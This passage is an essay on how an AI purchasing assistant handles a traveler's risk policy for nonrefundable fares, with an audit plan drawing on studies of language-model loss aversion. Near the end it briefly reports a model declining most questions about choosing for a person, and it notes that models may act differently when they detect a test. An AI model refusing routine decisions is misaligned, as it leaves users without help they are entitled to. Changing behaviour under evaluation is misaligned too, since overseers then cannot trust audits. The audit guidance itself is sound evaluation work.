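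*Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) argues that algorithms should help people reach the choice they would make on careful reflection. Its main example is Save More Tomorrow, a program in which workers talked to a financial consultant and could commit part of their future pay raises to retirement savings. Of 315 employees, 286 wanted the consultation. Among those who had it, 28 percent raised their savings immediately, 56 percent chose to start with their next raise, and 16 percent did neither. The consultant had noticed that large recommendations led people to do nothing, so he capped the suggested increase at 5 percent unless someone was willing to go further. An AI assistant could likewise begin by suggesting a small risk policy.

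Ludwig and colleagues also suggest a way to check whether people have made up their minds. If they have, more information and suggestions shouldn't change their choices much. An assistant could show the traveler the same year in a different format a few days later and see whether the answer stays the same.

### Losses and the willingness to delegate

The way an assistant words its request can also affect the answer. In *Humans' Use of AI Assistance* (*Management Science*, 2025), Bockstedt and Buckman ran several studies in which participants could delegate a decision task to a human or an AI. Depending on the version, participants either earned money for good performance or started with a sum and lost some of it for poor performance.

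When they stood to gain money, participants strongly preferred the human assistant, even when they had evidence that the AI did the task better. When they stood to lose money, they delegated to the human and the AI at similar rates. The result held across levels of task difficulty and amounts of money. Bockstedt and Buckman present evidence that the prospect of losses made people more aware of the situation, and that this awareness explains the difference.

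Other experiments have produced conflicting results about how people behave towards algorithms. *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?* (2024) tested in a laboratory whether loss aversion could reduce people's distrust of algorithms and found that it seemed to increase it. In *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026), participants acting as lenders were more willing from the start to delegate to an algorithm than to a human. Borrowers were less likely to repay if the lender had delegated the decision, particularly to an algorithm, because they felt the lender had made little effort.

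Bockstedt and Buckman's result is about who gets the task, so it doesn't show that people who dislike losses will let an AI take more risks for them. It does suggest that whoever writes the request may be tempted to frame the choice as a loss. "You are losing $320 a year on refundable fares" may win more approvals than "you could save $320 a year," though both describe the same tickets. Because a traveler who agrees to one wording and refuses the other hasn't decided yet, the assistant should give the comparison both ways, including the $200 the traveler loses each time a cheap ticket goes unused.

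### One year's policy

Suppose the traveler agrees to the following terms in January.

| Term | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Up to twenty flights, nonrefundable instead of refundable |
| Largest single stake | $250 |
| Total loss limit | $800, compared with buying refundable tickets |
| Exclusions | Any trip with more than a one in six chance of falling through |
| Asking again | After any cancellation whose cause could affect other trips, and next January |
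| Reports | A running total, with every wasted ticket listed |
| Stopping | One message, effective from the next booking |

The assistant shows the traveler what would happen over a hundred years with the odds from the earlier example. In one year out of twenty, every trip falls through, and in the other years about 5 percent of trips do.

| Trips canceled | Years out of 100 | Result without the limit | Result with the limit |
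|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | +$800 | +$800 |
| One | 36 | +$560 | +$560 |
| Two | 19 | +$320 | +$320 |
| Three | 6 | +$80 | +$80 |
| Four or more, but not all | 2 | −$160 or worse | −$160 or worse |
| All | 5 | −$4,000 | −$800 |

The limit requires a switch to refundable fares as soon as another wasted ticket would take the loss past $800. It raises the average gain from $320 to about $480. If the traveler's λ is 2.5, the value of the year rises from about +14 to about +414. A loss limit normally reduces the average gain on a series of good, independent bets, but this one increases it because a string of cancellations is a sign that more will follow that year.

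These figures assume that the traveler books each trip after the previous one is over. If they book six trips in January, all six tickets could go to waste before the limit has any effect. The assistant can prevent this by counting every ticket for a future trip as lost when it checks the limit.

### Quitting after three cancellations

By the end of March, the traveler's first three trips have all fallen through. They are $600 behind and tell the assistant to stop.

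The assistant should make the next booking refundable without arguing. Then it should ask once why the trips fell through, because the answer determines whether quitting is a good idea.

If the three cancellations have one cause, such as an illness or a client in trouble, the traveler is right to quit. Under the policy's odds, three cancellations at the start of the year leave a 99.7 percent chance that this is a year in which every trip fails. After a single canceled first trip, such a year is already as likely as an ordinary one. The assistant should have asked about the cause in January, as the policy required, instead of waiting for the traveler to lose patience.

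Suppose instead that the causes were a snowstorm, a sick child and a clash of dates. Three unrelated causes are weak evidence about the next seventeen trips, though the assistant might cautiously double its ordinary-year estimate of the chance that a trip is canceled, to 10 percent. With the limit still in force, carrying on would gain about $170 on average and could lose at most another $200. A cancellation on any of the next five trips would end the policy, and the chance of at least one is 41 percent. The traveler has only a one in six chance of finishing the year ahead, but that isn't a reason to quit, because quitting won't recover the $600.

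The assistant should tell the traveler this and offer to resume. If the traveler still says no, it should leave the matter until next January.

There are reasons for holding the traveler to the agreement. They saw the bad years in the table and accepted them, and people who quit after bad luck but never after good luck will lose much of what the policy was meant to gain. A believer in resolute choice would add that nothing relevant has changed since January. If the traveler had asked in advance for the policy to continue for two more tickets after any request to stop, the assistant could reasonably go ahead with those two after reminding them why. Without such a request, it would be risking another $200 of the traveler's money against their latest instruction, for an average gain of about $30.

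Stopping without comment is simpler, and some people will prefer it. They shouldn't have to defend a decision about their own money to software. But a traveler who wrongly thinks that three cancellations make a fourth more likely would probably want to be told about the mistake. One short explanation lets them correct it, and repeating the explanation would be nagging.

If the traveler adopts the policy every January and drops it every March, the assistant should stop treating the January choice as their real preference. They might be better off with a narrower policy, such as one with a $400 limit or one that covers only trips they feel sure about, or with going back to refundable fares.

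### What to report, and how

Most of what the traveler knows about the policy will come from the assistant's messages. If the assistant writes only when a ticket goes to waste, the traveler will get a few messages a year, each about losing $200, and won't hear about the seventeen or eighteen tickets that each saved $40. This encourages the traveler to judge each loss without counting the earlier savings, which is how people come to abandon a series of good bets.

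Reporting only the total has the opposite fault, because it can hide problems. Suppose the policy also covers ten declined warranties at $50 each. A total of +$340 could mean that no appliance broke, saving $500, while four wasted tickets led to a net loss of $160 on the flights. The traveler would have no reason to ask whether the assistant is underestimating cancellations. A total can also hide a purchase that broke the rules, or a large loss in an otherwise good month.

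Rabin and Bazerman repeat the economist Richard Thaler's advice to look at risky investments less often, to feel fewer of the losses on the 45 percent of days when the stock market falls. This is sensible for someone managing their own feelings, but it is a bad rule for an assistant to impose, because the losses are also evidence about the assistant's work.

The assistant can report each loss promptly, along with the year's results so far and the number of losses expected: "Your Denver trip was canceled, which cost $200. You are $160 behind for the year after eight tickets. We expected about one cancellation by now, and this is the second." The comparison with the expected number matters because Rabin and Bazerman also advise judging a decision by the reasoning behind it when there are too few results to judge by. Two cancellations instead of one could easily be chance, but five would suggest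 that the estimate was wrong.

When a running total is below zero, some people will want to carry on just to get back to even because, according to prospect theory, each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. A traveler who is $600 behind might then insist on cheap tickets even after falling ill. The report should therefore give the outlook for the remaining trips separately from the total so far.

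The assistant should always make the full list of purchases available, sorted by type and with the reason for each loss. It should put the instructions for stopping in the same place in every report, whether the results are good or bad. Showing them only beside losses would prompt the traveler to quit, and putting them only in the settings would make quitting harder than the traveler agreed to.

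## Testing how the assistant itself handles losses and bundles

An assistant may not follow a sensible risk policy even when the traveler has agreed to it. Its language model may weigh losses differently from the policy, whatever the traveler has said. It may also judge each ticket alone, because a language model keeps nothing from one session to the next unless the surrounding software supplies a record. If twenty bookings run in twenty separate sessions, the model considers only one ticket in each, much as Samuelson's colleague considered only one toss.

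### How models choose by default

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, gave nine models choices between a sure amount and a 50/50 gamble, with stakes of up to £12. The models' estimated loss aversion (λ) ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 for people in the largest meta-analysis. GPT-5.2, GPT-5 nano, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 took the gamble at least 94 percent of the time when it paid more on average than the sure amount, and at most 10 percent of the time when it paid less. Others were less reliable, such as Llama 4 Maverick, which took only 32 percent of the better gambles, and GPT-4o mini, which took 54 percent of the worse ones.

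A model with a λ in that range would accept one of Samuelson's bets, or buy one nonrefundable ticket, without bundling anything. That ticket happens to be right for the traveler with twenty trips and an agreed policy, but it is wrong for somebody with a λ of 2.5 who flies once a year. An auditor who checked only the frequent flier would see twenty correct purchases and wouldn't notice that the model had ignored the user's preferences.

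Mikaelson and colleagues tested some of the newer versions that have replaced several of these models. They measured the sure amount each model treated as equal to an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and checked whether that amount depended on who would receive the tokens. In a separate test with dollars, they raised the gamble's average payoff from $10 to $10 million and recorded what share of that average each model would give up for certainty.

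| Model | Sure amount, choosing for itself | Sure amount, choosing for a person | Share given up at $10 | Share given up at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.5 | 9.5 | about 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.5 | 9.1 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | about 10% | about 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.1 | 8.0 | about 5% | about 15% |

The sure amounts went up in whole tokens, so 9.5 is as close to risk neutral as the test could measure. All four models became more cautious as the stakes rose, which means an audit using $200 tickets won't predict how the same assistant handles a pension. None of these gambles included a possible loss, so they don't measure loss aversion.

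Among the models that Mikaelson and colleagues examined more closely, Opus 5's sure amount moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw eleven such choices together or one at a time. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 didn't change. This shows that grouping questions can change some models' answers, but it doesn't test bundling, because the models never had to add the gambles up.

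*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more cautious, even when they were prompted to be less so. This is compatible with most newer models being nearly risk neutral, since the training could make a model more cautious without making it very cautious.

### Copying the people in the prompt

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, asked whether models pick up loss aversion from descriptions of human behavior. They ran 100 separate sessions each of GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5-72B in every condition. Each session described an experiment in which people could accept or refuse coin tosses that won $6 or lost between $2 and $7. In one version, most people refused a toss that could lose $5. In the other, most people accepted even the toss that could lose $6. The model then chose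 whether to accept or refuse the same tosses.

In a later study, the models read the summary of a real meta-analysis of loss aversion before choosing. The table gives the average λ that Yechiam and Tarabeih estimated from the models' choices.

| What the model had read | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| An experiment in which most people avoided losses | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| An experiment in which most people accepted even bets | 1.07 | 0.94 |
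| Summary of Brown and colleagues (average human λ of 1.96) | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Summary of Yechiam and Zeif (average human λ of 1.07) | 1.04 | 1.05 |

With nothing to read, GPT-4o had a λ of 1.09. The summary by Brown and colleagues raised it to 1.79, although their paper describes loss aversion as a disproportionate response to losses. GPT-4o accepted about twice as many bets after reading the summary that reported almost no loss aversion as after reading Brown and colleagues' summary. When it read the full papers instead, the difference fell to about 50 percent, and its λ after Brown and colleagues' paper was 1.52. For Qwen, the difference between the two summaries was only 9 percent.

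The summaries may have changed the models' answers partly because the models were following an instruction. Yechiam and Tarabeih told them to answer using only the information provided, which could reasonably be read as "answer as these people would." The imaginary experiment came without that instruction and still changed both models' answers, by about the same amount whether it had 43 participants or 10,583.

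Another of their studies is more worrying for an assistant that learns from its user. It used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which traded one for one. The prompts described people choosing 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas, and so on. Anybody would choose the larger sum, so these choices don't show that people like Tenits better. Both models still favored Tenits, about as strongly as when the prompts described people giving up money to get Tenits.

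GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 are old, and newer models may copy other people's choices less. Mikaelson and colleagues compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 on choices set in realistic situations. The situation changed GPT-4o's choices in ten of their test cases and GPT-5.6's in only one. But they didn't show either model what other people had chosen, so an auditor still has to check whether newer models copy less.

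### Reading a user's past refusals

An assistant that reads ten years of a traveler's receipts for refundable tickets is in a similar position to those models. If it copies the traveler's past choices without considering what they reveal, it will buy the refundable fare again, perhaps after the traveler has agreed to a policy against it.

The assistant may also copy a traveler's past choices from too little evidence. If a model gives 43 people the same weight as 10,583, it might give three receipts the same weight as three hundred. The assistant's own purchases also soon become part of the history, so a few refundable tickets it bought by mistake in January could look by June like more evidence that the traveler wants them.

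Two other studies suggest that a person's records can make a model too loss-averse or too cautious. In *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026), giving models a personal profile raised their loss aversion to the researchers' benchmark levels or beyond. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini stood in for real survey respondents and were generally more cautious than those respondents. Switching between English and Chinese also changed the models' answers.

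The tone of the records can matter as well as their content. In a working paper on AI agents that invest, Zheng found that an agent's memories biased its investment decisions up or down, depending on whether the memories were positive or negative. A log that includes complaints about wasted tickets but omits the savings from all the others might bias a travel assistant in the same way.

Yechiam and Tarabeih found that when GPT-4o answered all six coin tosses at once instead of one after another, the description of human behavior affected its choices only on the toss with an equal win and loss, where copying that behavior didn't change the average payoff. So presenting decisions together may make an assistant less likely to repeat old refusals, apart from any effect of combining the bets' odds.

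### Wording, instructions and repeated bets

A model that handles a coin toss well may handle a choice about a plane ticket differently. Payne (*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, 2025) gave five models three options with the same average outcome but different risks, and set the same odds in different stories. The models were GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4 without it. Newer versions have since replaced all of them.

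The models chose the riskiest play 86 percent of the time when a sports team was losing and the safest play 89 percent of the time when the game was tied. In a story about changing careers, they were instead more cautious when facing a loss. In a story about a business merger, gains and losses made little difference. When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 only the numbers, without a story, the effect of gains and losses disappeared.

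Some of this may be sensible. A team that is 15 points behind with two minutes left gains nothing from a safe play that saves half a point, regardless of the stated averages. Either way, an auditor should word the test the way real bookings are worded.

Telling a model how cautious to be doesn't always work. In *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities* (2025), Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues told ten models to act as a very cautious person or a risk-loving one, then offered them ten choices between a safer and a riskier bet. Most changed their choices as instructed, but Llama 3.1 8B barely moved, and DeepSeek-chat took more risk when told to be cautious. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini mostly stayed close to risk neutral across the roles they were given. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek Reasoner were more cautious when told they were a woman than when told they were a man. An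 auditor should therefore also change the user's name and gender and check that the model's choices stay the same.

*Large language models capable of distinguishing between single and repeated gambles* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of bundling. The researchers offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favorable bets, such as an even chance of winning 2,000 yuan or losing 500, to play either once or repeatedly. Using a statistical model, they estimated that GPT-4 accepted about 74 percent of single bets and 87 percent of repeated ones, while GPT-3.5 accepted about 87 and 92 percent. Like people, both models were more willing to accept repeated bets. But these models are several generations old, and the researchers told them that the bet would repeat, whereas an assistant usually has to work that out from a calendar.

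In a master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Myopic Loss Aversion (MLA) Revisited Experiments with Homo Sapiens and Homo Silicus*, Wang (2025) repeated Gneezy and Potters's experiment with people and with agents based on DeepSeek. Both showed myopic loss aversion, investing less when they saw results often. This pattern did not hold when people could consult DeepSeek. Those who accepted its advice became more attached to what they were already doing, while those who rejected it showed the reverse effect, investing more when they saw results often. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this, so an audit should also examine what users do with the assistant's recommendations.

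A model that acts cautiously may not share a cautious person's reasons. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models what they would pay to play a game whose average payoff is infinite. Most named a modest sum, as people do. But when the researchers changed the number of plays or the player's money, the models' answers often shifted toward calculation and stopped resembling human ones. An assistant may therefore agree with its user about one bet but disagree when the terms change.

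### An audit

None of these researchers tested a deployed personal agent over many real decisions. OpenAI's Dots already make purchases, and Marks and Vollberg note that the trading platform Robinhood lets customers authorize AI agents to trade for them. Whoever designs or checks such an assistant will have to test it directly, with the same model, software and access to records as the version the user will have.

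1. Write down the right answer to every offer before running anything. The answers come from the user's agreed policy, not from the auditor's view of a good bet.
2. Offer the same decisions together in a list, one at a time in a single session, and one at a time in separate sessions. State the expected number of decisions each time, so that only the grouping changes.
3. Change how the outcomes are linked while keeping each decision's odds the same.
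4. Change how much money the user has in reserve.
5. Add offers that the assistant should refuse, including bets that lose money on average and trips that the policy excludes.
6. Run everything with and without the user's past purchases.
7. Ask for the assistant's probability estimates separately from its choice.

In the second step, the auditor should also separately vary how often the assistant sees results and how often it decides. People become cautious mainly from deciding often, but this may not be true of a model.

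Samuelson's bet makes a good first test. Suppose the user has a λ of 2.5 and has agreed to judge bets by their total. They should refuse one bet if no others are coming, and accept two. The last column shows a bet that loses money on average, with an even chance of winning $100 or losing $150.

| How the assistant decides | One bet, no others expected | Two bets together | Two expected bets, in separate sessions | The losing bet |
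|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the policy | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts both | Refuses |
| Goes by the average alone | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts both | Refuses |
| Judges every bet alone | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses both | Refuses |
| Combines bets only within a session | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses both | Refuses |
| Takes any risk | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts both | Accepts |

### Reading the failures

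An assistant that accepts the single bet isn't using the user's attitude to risk. Stating that attitude more clearly may help, but given the results from DeepSeek-chat and GPT-5, the auditor should rerun the test to check. A firm rule in the purchasing software is safer than an instruction to the model.

If the assistant refuses the two bets offered together, the auditor should ask it for the possible totals. If it gets them wrong, the problem is probably arithmetic, which a calculator can fix. If it gets them right and still refuses, it is either scoring each toss separately or using a higher λ than the user's. The auditor can find out which by offering a longer series. An assistant that scores each toss separately at a λ of 2.5 will refuse any number of tosses, while one that judges the total will accept ten tosses even at a λ of 10.

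An assistant that combines bets only within a session has the right attitude to risk but lacks a record of its bets in other sessions. Without that record, it can also take too much risk. If the traveler asks for six $200 tickets in January, the policy's $800 loss limit allows four nonrefundable ones, and the other two should be refundable. But if six sessions each bought one ticket without a shared record, none would count the others' purchases toward the limit, and all six tickets would be nonrefundable, putting $1,200 at risk. The remedy is a running total of possible losses that every session must read before it buys and update afterward.

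To test for linked outcomes, the auditor can describe twenty nonrefundable tickets, each with a 10 percent chance of cancellation, bought at once and with no loss limit. The cancellations are independent in one version, while in the other a single event cancels all twenty trips or none. Both versions gain $320 on average, but for a traveler with a λ of 2.5, the independent tickets have a value of about +267 and the linked ones −280, so the right answer changes from yes to no. If the assistant says yes to both, the auditor should ask it for the chance of losing more than $1,000, which is about 1 in 2,400 for the independent tickets and 1 in 10 for the linked ones. If the assistant gives the right figures and still buys the linked tickets, it has calculated the risk correctly but failed to account for the traveler's aversion to losses.

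The auditor can test reserves with a similar pair of cases, offering a hundred of Samuelson's tosses to a user with $10,000 and to one with $300, who is far more likely to go broke along the way. The assistant should report that difference and ask before risking money the user needs. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that models playing poker differed in how they adapted when their own resources were limited, though each kept a fairly stable style, with styles ranging from conservative to aggressive.

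The excluded trips test whether the assistant considers anything besides the numbers. Mikaelson and colleagues found that when OpenAI's models picked the option with the higher average, 35 percent of GPT-4o's answers never engaged with the situation, compared with 93 percent of GPT-5.6's. A model that ignores the situation could book a tight connection for someone flying to a wedding because tight connections work out better on average.

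If the assistant's choices change when the auditor adds old receipts, it is letting the traveler's habits override the policy. The auditor can test whether it is reasoning about the history or just copying it by adding an uninformative receipt. Suppose the traveler once bought a refundable ticket for $240 when the nonrefundable one cost $245. Like choosing 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, that purchase reveals nothing about caution, because the refundable ticket was also cheaper. If the assistant becomes more cautious after reading the receipt, it shouldn't see the purchase history when it chooses a fare.

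The separate probability estimates can show where a bad choice came from. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026), models chose between a safe and a risky investment after seeing irrelevant pictures. Cheerful pictures raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but hardly changed the models' estimates of whether the risky investment was good. Correcting those estimates wouldn't have helped, because they were already about right. Asking a model how a loss would feel is a poor substitute for observing its choices. Most of Marks and Vollberg's models rated gains as stronger than equal losses when they saw one outcome at a time, but this difference mostly disappeared in their choices.

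An auditor should count questions the assistant declines to answer separately from bets it turns down, because a traveler whose assistant won't decide is left without a ticket. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer 69 percent of Mikaelson and colleagues' questions about choosing tokens for a person. In one scenario about an AI system's own autonomy, it declined 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent when the sure option did, so an auditor should also swap the order of the options.

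A single run in which the assistant follows the policy is weak evidence, because the same model can answer the same question differently. Even if it follows the policy in all of 50 runs, it could still be failing up to about 6 percent of the time. At that rate, a year with twenty tickets would have a 71 percent chance of at least one wrong ticket. If it follows the policy in all of 300 runs, the failure rate is probably below 1 percent, and the chance of a wrong ticket that year below about 18 percent.

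Models may also behave differently when they can tell that they are in a test. Before giving the assistant a card, the traveler can have it spend a few months recording which fare it would have bought for each real trip, then compare those choices with the policy. The company should repeat the audit whenever it changes the model, because the new model may handle losses differently under the same policy.
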